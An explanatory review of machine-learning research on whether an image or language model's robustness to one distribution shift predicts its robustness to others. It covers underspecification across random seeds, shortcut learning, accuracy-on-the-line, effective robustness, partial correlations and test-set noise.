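# Does robustness to one distribution shift predict robustness to others?

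## The question and the background it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of the object in it. Developers train one on a large set of labelled pictures, then measure how often it is right on pictures not used in training. They often end up with many classifiers that do equally well on this measure. Suppose a developer has fifty, each right on about 76% of ordinary photographs, and one is more accurate than the rest on blurred photographs. The finished product will have to classify blurred pictures, but also pixelated ones and photographs from countries that are not represented in the training data. Is the classifier that is most accurate on blurred photographs also the best choice for those?

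Researchers have started from different expectations. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced a widely used test of images degraded by blur, noise, simulated weather and similar damage. They wrote that progress on it "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous". In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, a study of language models, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) see no reason in advance why a model that does well on one unfamiliar test set should do well on another that departs from the training data in a different way. Everyday usage is closer to the first view, since people often speak of robustness as a single quantity, like accuracy, as Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) note in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

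### Terms

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data on which it is later tested or used. For example, a classifier of eye scans might be trained on images from four types of camera and then used at a new clinic that has a fifth type. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out data from the same source as the training data; the 76% above is an example. A stress test is a test set altered or chosen to check how a model behaves under a particular shift. One example is a set of blurred copies of the ordinary test photographs. Shifted accuracy here means accuracy on a stress test.

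One training program can produce many different classifiers because training involves chance. The network starts with random weights (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) and sees the examples in random order. A random seed is a number that fixes both, so running the same program with seed 1 and then seed 2 produces two different networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifty copies of one network, each with a different seed. They use "underspecification" to mean that one training procedure can return many models that are equally accurate in distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

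One of their illustrations uses a standard model of epidemics instead of a neural network. In this model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Case counts from the first weeks determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, infections grow at 0.2 a day both when β = 0.4 and D = 5 and when β = 0.3 and D = 10. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but the five-day disease peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the ten-day disease with about 30%. A program that fits only the early counts will return one or the other depending on where its search starts.

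A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails under some shifts. If nearly every training photograph of a cow shows grass, a model may learn to rely on the grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. The network can therefore get the right answer from shape, position or the number of white pixels. All three rules also work on held-out pictures from the same source, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. A stress test that randomizes the objects' size breaks the pixel-count rule but not the position rule,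 while one that moves the objects breaks the position rule but not the pixel-count rule. So a model can pass one stress test by relying on the same feature that makes it fail the other.

The random seed can affect which rule a classifier learns only where the training data leave that choice open. D'Amour and colleagues contrast such underspecification with cases like that of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink around lesions doctors had already judged cancerous. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the image, so a classifier has to use the ink to reach the highest possible in-distribution accuracy. Copies trained with different seeds should therefore all learn this shortcut, and all fifty would fail on patients whose lesions nobody has marked.

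The last term is invariance, the property that a model's answer does not change when a given irrelevant feature changes. For example, a model should still label a photograph of a teapot "teapot" after the photograph is slightly darkened. In symbols, f(T(x)) = f(x), where f is the model, x the input and T the change. Invariance alone does not make a model accurate, since a model that answers "teapot" to every input is invariant to every change. Invariance is always defined relative to a particular T, so another way to ask the question about the fifty classifiers is whether training tends to produce invariances one at a time or several together.

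### The test sets

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into synthetic and natural ones. A synthetic shift comes from editing existing test items, for example by adding noise or blur to images. A natural shift occurs in unedited data, such as photographs from another country, camera or collection effort. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and can be specified exactly, for example as a set amount of blur. Natural shifts are closer to what happens when a model is in use, but usually several things change at once and the changes can't be specified precisely. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training models on Google StreetView images of shop fronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then changing the country (to France), the year or the camera while holding the other two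 fixed.

Most of the image experiments start from ImageNet. The version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* has 1,000 classes of object, about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, all from Flickr and other search engines. Most papers report accuracy on the validation photographs, so that is usually what in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet means. Four stress tests for ImageNet classifiers recur:

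- ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs. It is the main synthetic test.
- ImageNetV2 consists of 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating ImageNet's own collection procedure as closely as they could.
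- ObjectNet, from Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, holds 50,000 photographs of household objects that paid workers posed in their own homes, with background, rotation and viewpoint set at random; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which is the kind of picture that ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out.

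The word "natural" needs some care with ObjectNet, whose pictures are unedited but show scenes that people arranged on purpose. Because ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes, Taori and colleagues compare scores on it with scores on ImageNet photographs of those same classes, so that the difference does not simply reflect easier or harder categories.

For text, the recurring task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), contains 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a stress test for models trained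 on such pairs. HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Half are designed to mislead a model that takes the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" but does not imply it. HANS does not fit well as either a synthetic or a natural shift, because its sentences are artificial but are not edits of existing test items.

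### Which models are being compared

A cross-shift correlation is the correlation between performance on one shift and performance on another, measured over a stated set of models. The choice of set matters because studies that appear to ask the same question have used three quite different ones.

Some studies compare copies of a single model that differ only in random seed. The developer with fifty classifiers needs this comparison, having settled on a training procedure and now having to pick one of the resulting models. Other studies compare training methods, such as ordinary training and training on pictures with added noise, to test whether a method that helps under one shift helps under another. This matters to someone designing a training procedure. Still other studies compare a mixed collection of models that differ in architecture, size, training data and method all at once. The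 204 ImageNet models of Taori and colleagues, which range from the early network AlexNet to much larger recent ones, are one such collection, and so is any catalogue of public models from which a user might choose.

The answers can differ even when every measurement is sound. The figures below are invented. All six models have 76% in-distribution accuracy. Three were trained in the ordinary way and three with added noise.

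| Training method | Seed | Accuracy on blurred images | Accuracy on pixelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 40% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 42% | 32% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 44% | 30% |
| With noise | 1 | 60% | 54% |
| With noise | 2 | 62% | 52% |
| With noise | 3 | 64% | 50% |

Among copies trained with the same method but different seeds, those that do better on blurred images do worse on pixelated ones, with a correlation of −1. Across methods, accuracy on the two rises together. Training with noise raises the average from 42% to 62% on blur and from 32% to 52% on pixelation, and the correlation over all six models is 0.95. Suppose we add three copies of an older network that is right on only 60% of ordinary photographs, and that these copies score 20%, 22% and 24% on blur and 14%, 12% and 10% on pixelation. The correlation over the nine models rises to 0.98, although the order within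 each group of three is still exactly reversed.

The older network raises the correlation because it is worse at everything. Mixed collections contain many such differences, and the next section explains two measures, effective robustness and partial correlation, that remove the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy predicts. Boglioni and colleagues raise a related concern about comparing different pretrained language models, which also vary in size and general quality. They instead compare snapshots of one model at successive points in a single training run. This is similar to comparing seeds, except that the snapshots also differ in how much training the model has had.

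### A correlation does not pick the winner

Even when results on two shifts are strongly correlated, the best model on one may not be the best on the other. In the table, the correlation between blur and pixelation is 0.95 across the six models. The third noise-trained copy does best on blur, at 64%, but the other two noise-trained copies beat it on pixelated images.

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives a geometric reason to expect this. If we plot each model as a point, with its score on one shift on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis, correlated scores form a slanted ellipse. Because the ellipse has rounded ends, its rightmost point and its highest point are in different places. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse thinner and brings the two points closer together. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, then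 for two models drawn at random, the chance that the one ahead on the first shift is also ahead on the second is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 67% for r = 0.5 and 86% for r = 0.9. The best of fifty models on the first shift is much less likely to also be the best on the second, because it must beat forty-nine others instead of one. In simulations run by a reader who replied to Lewis, the same item topped both lists more than half the time once r exceeded 0.95.

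A model clearly better than a random pick may be enough for the developer, though, and even a modest correlation can help find one. Under the same bell-shaped assumption, the best of fifty models on blur lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean on blur, and r times that many above the mean on pixelation. Suppose the fifty scores on pixelated images have a standard deviation of two percentage points. With r = 0.5, choosing by blur gains on average a little over two points on pixelated images compared with choosing at random, while testing on pixelated images directly would gain about four and a half. With r = 0, choosing by blur gains nothing. If the fifty models hardly differ on pixelated images, even a perfect correlation helps very little.

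## Ordinary accuracy as a common cause, and how to remove it

Across real models, as with the older network in the invented example above, accuracy on ordinary test data often predicts accuracy on shifted data very closely.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to measure how close this link is. Within each comparison, they kept the source of the training data fixed and varied almost everything else, including architecture, model size, random seed, length of training and number of training examples. The models included neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression. Many of the comparisons used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy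 on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the vertical axis.

They stretched both axes before fitting a line, because accuracy can't go above 100% and a straight line in plain percentages has to fail somewhere. The probit scale replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), has a similar effect. For example, an invented line on the probit scale with slope 1 and offset −0.44 pairs an in-distribution accuracy of 50% with a shifted accuracy of 33%, 90% with 80%, and 99% with 97%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 2 as models improve, even though every model is on the same line, so a small gap is not in itself a sign of unusual robustness.

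On this scale, many of the fits were very tight, as measured by R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected by the original procedure | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second such test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures of the same classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
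| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs from 243 automatic cameras | Photographs from 48 other cameras | 0.881 for pretrained models, 0.536 for models trained from scratch | 66 and 63 |

The models lose accuracy under these shifts. A standard network drops 8 or 9 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. But the loss is predictable from in-distribution accuracy, which earlier theory gave no reason to expect. That theory only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, based on a measure of distance between the distributions, and a model could land anywhere within that limit. When Miller and colleagues changed a network's settings, stopped its training early or gave it as little as 1% of the training images, it stayed on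 the line relating the two accuracies.

### Why two such shifts must correlate

Call in-distribution accuracy X and the two shifted accuracies A and B. Each shifted accuracy has a part that the line predicts from X and a residual, the amount by which the model is above or below the line. The predicted parts of A and B both come from X, so if both lines slope upwards they rise and fall together perfectly. Only the residuals are free to disagree. In terms of correlations,

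r(A,B) = r(X,A) · r(X,B) + √(1 − r(X,A)²) · √(1 − r(X,B)²) · r(residuals).

The last factor lies between −1 and 1, which limits how far r(A,B) can differ from the first term. Given the R² values for CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, and assuming the two fits cover the same models, r(A,B) must be at least 0.99. This would hold even if every model that did better than expected on one test set did correspondingly worse than expected on the other. More generally, if both fitted lines slope upward and their R² values add up to more than 1, r(A,B) must be positive. A high cross-shift correlation in a mixed collection of models may therefore add no information beyond the fact that A and B each follow X.

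Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which such lines appear. The inputs are points in d dimensions that form two round clouds, one for each class, centred at μ and −μ with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ answers according to the sign of θ·x. The probit of its accuracy works out to θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖), which measures how well the weights line up with the direction that separates the classes. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes μ a distance β in a random direction Δ. The probit of shifted accuracy is then

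(α/γ) × (probit of in-distribution accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The first term gives a line through the origin with slope α/γ. The second term depends on the angle between the weights and Δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term shrinks roughly as 1/√d and all the classifiers lie close to the line.

The same algebra suggests what correlation might remain once accuracy is removed. Suppose two shifts push in directions Δ₁ and Δ₂. A classifier's residuals are then proportional to θ·Δ₁ and θ·Δ₂. If the classifiers' weights scatter evenly in all directions apart from μ, those residuals correlate at about the cosine of the angle between Δ₁ and Δ₂. So in this model, any two shifts have a raw correlation close to 1 as long as the classifiers differ enough in accuracy, but the residuals correlate only if the shifts push in similar directions.

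Miller and colleagues point out that when several shifts all follow the line, the best model for any of them is the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy. This helps someone choosing among models whose accuracies differ, but not a developer whose fifty classifiers all have 76% in-distribution accuracy.

### Where the line weakens

Some shifts don't follow the line. Adding independent random noise of equal strength to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures gave an R² of only 0.44. A possible reason, based on the mathematical model, is that this noise changes how much the pictures vary in some directions relative to others. In real pictures, neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together, so pictures vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Independent pixel noise adds the same variation in every direction. To test this idea, Miller and colleagues added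 noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 pictures, and R² rose to 0.93. They also found that each corruption gave a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but did not explain why.

In-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy under shift least well on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue that models classify by whether they contain tumour. The training images come from three hospitals and the shifted test images from another, which stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs and after pretraining on ImageNet. Heavy random alteration of the training images narrowed it but did not eliminate it. For a shift like this one, in-distribution accuracy does not by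 itself make accuracy under the shift correlate with accuracy under other shifts.

### Where it slopes downwards

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) also use Camelyon17 as their main example in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID means in-distribution and OOD means out-of-distribution). They took ten networks that the data set's makers had trained with different seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They then produced another 24,000 with a method that trains 24 classifiers together and penalizes them for relying on the same features.

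For nearly every starting network, the classifiers trained for longer were slightly more accurate in distribution and less accurate at the new hospital. The deliberately varied classifiers covered a wider range and showed the pattern more clearly. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy, peaked and then fell.

Teney and colleagues then showed how easily a study can miss this. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten starting networks together, the falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical stripe of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and widely different shifted accuracy. Accuracy at the new hospital differs so much between starting networks that pooling them hides the trend within each one. Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, also hides any trade-off, because the models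 that do best under the shift have given up some in-distribution accuracy and are discarded before anyone tests them. As an example, Teney and colleagues cite a study that reported no correlation after tuning every method to 98–99% in-distribution accuracy, which left almost no variation in which a correlation could appear.

Teney and colleagues found falling trends on four of five further data sets. One consists of preprint abstracts to be sorted into 172 subject categories, with test abstracts from a different period than the training abstracts. Another is Waterbirds, where each background appears with one kind of bird in training and the other kind in testing. The evidence is limited, however, because Waterbirds is synthetic and was built so that the background misleads. On Camelyon17 the ordinary classifiers span only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy, and some of the trends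 are visible only on enlarged plots. The results show that the trend doesn't always rise, but they don't show that falling trends are common. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often they occur.

Mislabelled training data can also reverse the relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a version of the handwritten-digit set MNIST in which colour is a shortcut that becomes less reliable at test time. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when many were wrong. The same reversal appeared on satellite images with noisy labels, but not when training stopped before the networks had fitted every wrong label.

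### Do the benchmarks test shortcuts at all?

If shortcuts are common, falling lines should be common too, because a model that relies more on a shortcut gains accuracy in distribution and loses it when the shortcut fails. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the shortcut rarely fails in the usual benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, illustrates the danger with chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these X-rays show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and a model can learn to look for the tube. If the shifted test uses X-rays from a second hospital where most of the diagnosed patients also have tubes, a model that relies on the tube does well at both hospitals, and the points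 stay on a rising line. The model's reliance on the tube would show only in a test where the tube no longer predicts the diagnosis.

An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one condition for such a test: the misleading correlation must reverse under the shift, or its signal must be weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks with that reversal do not have a strong rising line. The 2025 paper found a strong rising line in most of the leading benchmark data sets it audited, and it recommends preferring those without one.

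"Misspecified" is a fair word for a benchmark meant to test for shortcuts. But for a user who will apply a model to next year's satellite images, the rising line on later satellite images is the right answer. The argument does make it less reassuring when models that do well on one popular benchmark also do well on another. This may happen because neither benchmark contains a shift that would separate models that use shortcuts from those that don't.

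A positive correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy over a whole test set can also hide negative correlations within parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and recorded which shifted test items each model got right. They then searched for a group of items, of a given size, on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

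On wildlife photographs from a camera location absent from training, the correlation was 0.89 over the whole test set but −0.77 on a group of 1,000 photographs, about 16% of the set. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a group of 55,000, which is 77% of the set, so the positive overall correlation must come from the other 23%. For PACS, where the test items are sketches, only a small group of 250 (about 6%) had a clearly negative correlation. Randomly chosen groups kept the strong positive correlation. Correlations were near zero on the items that most models got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations.

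The procedure searches for the same pattern it reports. The pattern also appears in fresh models, so it is a property of the items rather than of one batch of models, but this doesn't show that those 1,000 photographs will occur as a separate shift in practice. There is some sign that the X-ray group is a real subpopulation, because 68% of its patients have certain conditions of the lining of the lung, against 61% overall. According to the preprint, the rising line is "often" an artifact of pooling unlike items, while the abstract in the conference proceedings says only that it "can be" one.

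### Opposite slopes reverse the ranking

Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% in distribution. On shift A they score 70%, 75% and 80%, and on shift B they score 60%, 55% and 50%. In-distribution accuracy perfectly predicts accuracy on both shifts, but the best model on A is the worst on B.

The formula for r(A,B) also covers this case, and it shows that in-distribution accuracy, as a common cause, can make two kinds of robustness look opposed as well as like a single kind. In the wildlife example, let A be the whole shifted test set, with r(X,A) = 0.89, and B the group of 1,000 photographs, with r(X,B) = −0.77. The first term is −0.69 and the second can add or subtract at most 0.29, so r(A,B) must lie between −0.98 and −0.39. However strongly the residuals agreed, someone who picked the model with the best score on the whole test set would tend to get a worse-than-average model for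 those 1,000 photographs.

### Two ways to remove it

Taori and colleagues, working with their 204 ImageNet models, defined a measure that compares each model with others of the same ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁(f) is the in-distribution accuracy of model f, acc₂(f) is its shifted accuracy, and β is the baseline, the curve or line that predicts the second from the first. They fit β to models trained in the ordinary way. If ordinary models with 90% in distribution typically get 80% under the shift, a model with 90% and 84% has an effective robustness of 4 points.

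Positive effective robustness is not always desirable. Miller and colleagues note that a model can rise above the line by sometimes guessing at random. Suppose a ten-class model has 90% accuracy in distribution and 80% under the shift. If it guesses at random on half of all inputs, its accuracies fall to 50% and 45%. On the invented probit line from earlier, an ordinary model with 50% accuracy in distribution would get 33% under the shift, so the half-guessing model has an effective robustness of 12 points even though it is far worse than the original model on both tests. Miller and colleagues recommend that papers report both accuracies along with any measure of effective robustness.

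Partial correlation applies the same idea to a pair of shifts. Fit one line that predicts A from X and another that predicts B from X, over the same models, and correlate the two sets of residuals. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the same number directly:

r(residuals) = [r(A,B) − r(X,A) · r(X,B)] / √[(1 − r(X,A)²)(1 − r(X,B)²)].

If β is this fitted line, a model's residual is its effective robustness, and the partial correlation is the correlation between effective robustness on A and on B. If β is fitted to a different group of models, effective robustness may still rise or fall with X, in which case the common cause still affects the correlation.

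Here is an invented example with five models. All figures are percentages, or percentage points for the residuals.

| Model | In distribution | Shift A | Line for A | Residual A | Shift B | Line for B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 62 | 60 | +2 | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| 2 | 75 | 64 | 65 | −1 | 56 | 55 | +1 |
| 3 | 80 | 68 | 70 | −2 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| 4 | 85 | 74 | 75 | −1 | 66 | 65 | +1 |
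| 5 | 90 | 82 | 80 | +2 | 68 | 70 | −2 |

The raw correlation between accuracy on A and accuracy on B is 0.89. With x for in-distribution accuracy, the least-squares lines are x − 10 for A and x − 20 for B. Every model above the line for A is below the line for B by the same amount, and vice versa, so the partial correlation is −1. Each line accounts for 95% of the variation in accuracy on its shift, and with fits that close, the raw correlation cannot be lower than 0.89. Model 5 is the best choice among these five because it is the most accurate on both shifts. But if the residuals were also opposite among models with equal in-distribution accuracy, the model that did best on A would do worst on B.

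The residual correlation in this example also depends heavily on the shape of the baseline. The scores on A curve upwards as x rises and those on B curve downwards, so a quadratic baseline would pass through all five points for each shift and leave no residuals to correlate. Moving to the probit scale does not help, since the residual correlation stays at almost exactly −1. It is therefore worth plotting the residuals against in-distribution accuracy to see whether they form a curve before treating a partial correlation as evidence about robustness.

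Controlling for ordinary accuracy can also hide something the two kinds of robustness share. Suppose a network learns to recognize objects by shape, and this helps it on ordinary, blurred and pixelated photographs alike. The regression attributes to X the part of that benefit that goes with higher ordinary accuracy, so the partial correlation leaves it out. A partial correlation of zero would therefore show only that, among equally accurate models, doing better on one shift does not go with doing better on the other. The two kinds of robustness could still have something in common. Whether equally accurate models that do better on one shift also do better on the other is the developer's question, and Boglioni and colleagues asked it of language models using the same statistic. When models are trained on different data, deciding which test set counts as in distribution is a further problem,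 especially for large pretrained models.

### Noise in the tests

A test set is a finite sample, so a measured accuracy is a true accuracy plus some luck. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between the models. If luck on one test is independent of luck on the other, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

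This weakening is called attenuation. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 pictures, so the standard error for a model with 80% accuracy is 0.9 points. Suppose the true accuracies of fifty copies of a network have a standard deviation of 0.9 points on each of two such tests. Half the variation in scores is then luck, each test's reliability is 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as 0.4. With 50,000 pictures per test, it would be measured as 0.77. These figures overstate the luck somewhat, because all the models are tested on the same pictures and share some of it. In a mixed collection where accuracies spread over tens of points, luck of this size hardly matters.

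Noise can also make the correlation between two robustness tests look stronger than it is. Blurred and pixelated copies of the same photographs are not independent samples, so a model that happens to do well on those photographs scores higher on both tests.

Removing ordinary accuracy requires a reliable in-distribution test, because noise in that test creates false partial correlations between shifts. Suppose true in-distribution accuracy correlates at 0.95 with accuracy on each of two shifts, and the shifts have no other connection, so the true partial correlation is zero. If the in-distribution test has a reliability of 0.9, the regression removes only part of the common cause, and the measured partial correlation is 0.48.

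### How many models, and which ones

Correlations from a few models are imprecise. To differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, r has to exceed about 0.28 with 50 models, 0.63 with ten, and 0.88 with five, so the 0.89 in the five-model example is barely significant. An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 models and from −0.19 to 0.86 with ten. These intervals come from Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Attenuation makes a real correlation even harder to detect. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both tests have a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.25, and a study of 50 models will usually fail to detect it.

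All of this assumes that the models are independent draws from some population. Fifty models made up of ten seeds for each of five architectures carry less information than fifty independent models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues kept adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 610 models on Camelyon17 and 1,010 on a collection of object photographs. They also repeated the X-ray analysis, using one set of architecture families to find the group of items and another to check it. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

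Testing more models still leaves the choice of which models to include, and that choice can change r as much as the shifts themselves do. Suppose accuracy on each of two shifts equals in-distribution accuracy, minus a constant, plus random scatter that is independent for each shift and has a standard deviation of 2 points. If in-distribution accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across the models, the two shifts correlate at 0.96. If it has a standard deviation of 2 points, they correlate at 0.5, and if all the models are equally accurate, the correlation is zero. The partial correlation given in-distribution accuracy is also zero in the first two cases. In the third, in-distribution accuracy is the same for every model, so there is nothing to remove and the raw correlation answers the question. The developer's fifty classifiers are close to this third case, where true differences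 between models are smallest and noise in the tests therefore distorts the correlation most.

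## Identical training runs that differ only in random seed

Repeating a training run many times with only the random seed changed comes closest to the situation of the developer with fifty equally accurate classifiers. The resulting models have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, so the raw correlation between their scores on two stress tests doesn't need to be corrected for it.

### Fifty copies of one image classifier

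D'Amour and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the fifty copies mentioned earlier. After training on ImageNet, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. They also took BiT, a network that Google had already trained on a much larger picture collection, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on ImageNet thirty times. These copies averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. The BiT runs also differ in the kind of starting values used in fine-tuning, so they isolate the effect of the random seed slightly less well than the ResNet-50 runs do.

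All the copies then classified ImageNet-C images at the highest of the five severity levels and the ObjectNet images that show ImageNet classes. In the table below, "spread" is the standard deviation across copies. "Sampling error" is √(p(1 − p)/n), the usual estimate of how much an accuracy p measured on n images varies by chance. Here n is 50,000 for ImageNet and ImageNet-C and about 18,600 for ObjectNet. Accuracies are percentages, and the other figures are percentage points.

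| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | Sampling error | BiT accuracy | Spread | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 86.2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Pixelate | 19.7 | 2.4 | 0.18 | 55.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 46.2 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 51.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 72.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 52.0 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

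The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varies about twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. On pixelated photographs, accuracy is 17% at one standard deviation below the mean and 22% at one above. The BiT copies are much more accurate under every corruption, but their accuracy still depends on the seed, most of all on low-contrast photographs.

A copy that did well on one corruption was not reliably better on another. D'Amour and colleagues computed the correlations between corruptions, and between each corruption and ordinary accuracy. For both networks, the 95% interval for every correlation contained zero.

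### Could noise hide a correlation?

Sampling error in test scores weakens correlations, so it could in principle explain the near-zero results. This is not plausible for pixelation, where the ResNet-50 copies' scores have a spread of 2.4 points and a sampling error of about 0.2, so sampling error accounts for less than 1% of the variance. For contrast and motion blur, it accounts for less than 4%.

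For brightness, however, with a spread of 0.3 points and a sampling error of 0.22, about half the variance would come from sampling error. A true correlation of 0.5 between brightness and pixelation would then appear as about 0.34. For the BiT copies, the sampling error on brightness is as large as the spread.

But the usual formula overstates this luck. On ordinary ImageNet photographs it gives 0.19 points, although the ResNet-50 copies' scores spread by only 0.11. The formula treats every picture as a toss of the same coin, whereas in practice nearly all copies get the easy pictures right and the hardest ones wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gives a better estimate for repeated training runs. Apart from a factor very close to 1, it is

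real variance = observed variance − (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of copies that get picture i right. The sum is the variance that would arise if each copy's success on one picture had nothing to do with its success on any other. A picture that every copy gets right adds nothing to it, and a picture that half of them get right adds the most. On CIFAR-10, Jordan found that the usual formula overstated the variance by about 2.5 times. If the same is true of brightened photographs, luck makes up about a fifth of the ResNet-50 variance on brightness, and a true correlation of 0.5 with pixelation would appear as about 0.44.

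Luck that two tests share can't explain the low correlations either, since it makes correlations look stronger.

The small number of copies is a bigger limitation. With 50 ResNet-50 copies, an observed correlation just below the significance threshold of 0.28 has a 95% interval that reaches 0.52, so the result for any single pair of corruptions rules out only true correlations above about 0.5. With 30 BiT copies, the threshold is 0.36 and the limit is about 0.64. If the observed correlation is exactly zero, the limits fall to 0.28 for ResNet-50 and 0.36 for BiT. A study with 50 copies would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about 44% of the time.

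The six pairs formed by the four corruptions give stronger evidence together than any one pair does alone. If the true correlation were 0.3 for every pair and the pairs were independent, the chance that all six would come out non-significant would be about 0.7%. The real chance is somewhat higher because the pairs share corruptions and models. One or two pairs could still be moderately correlated, but it is unlikely that all six are.

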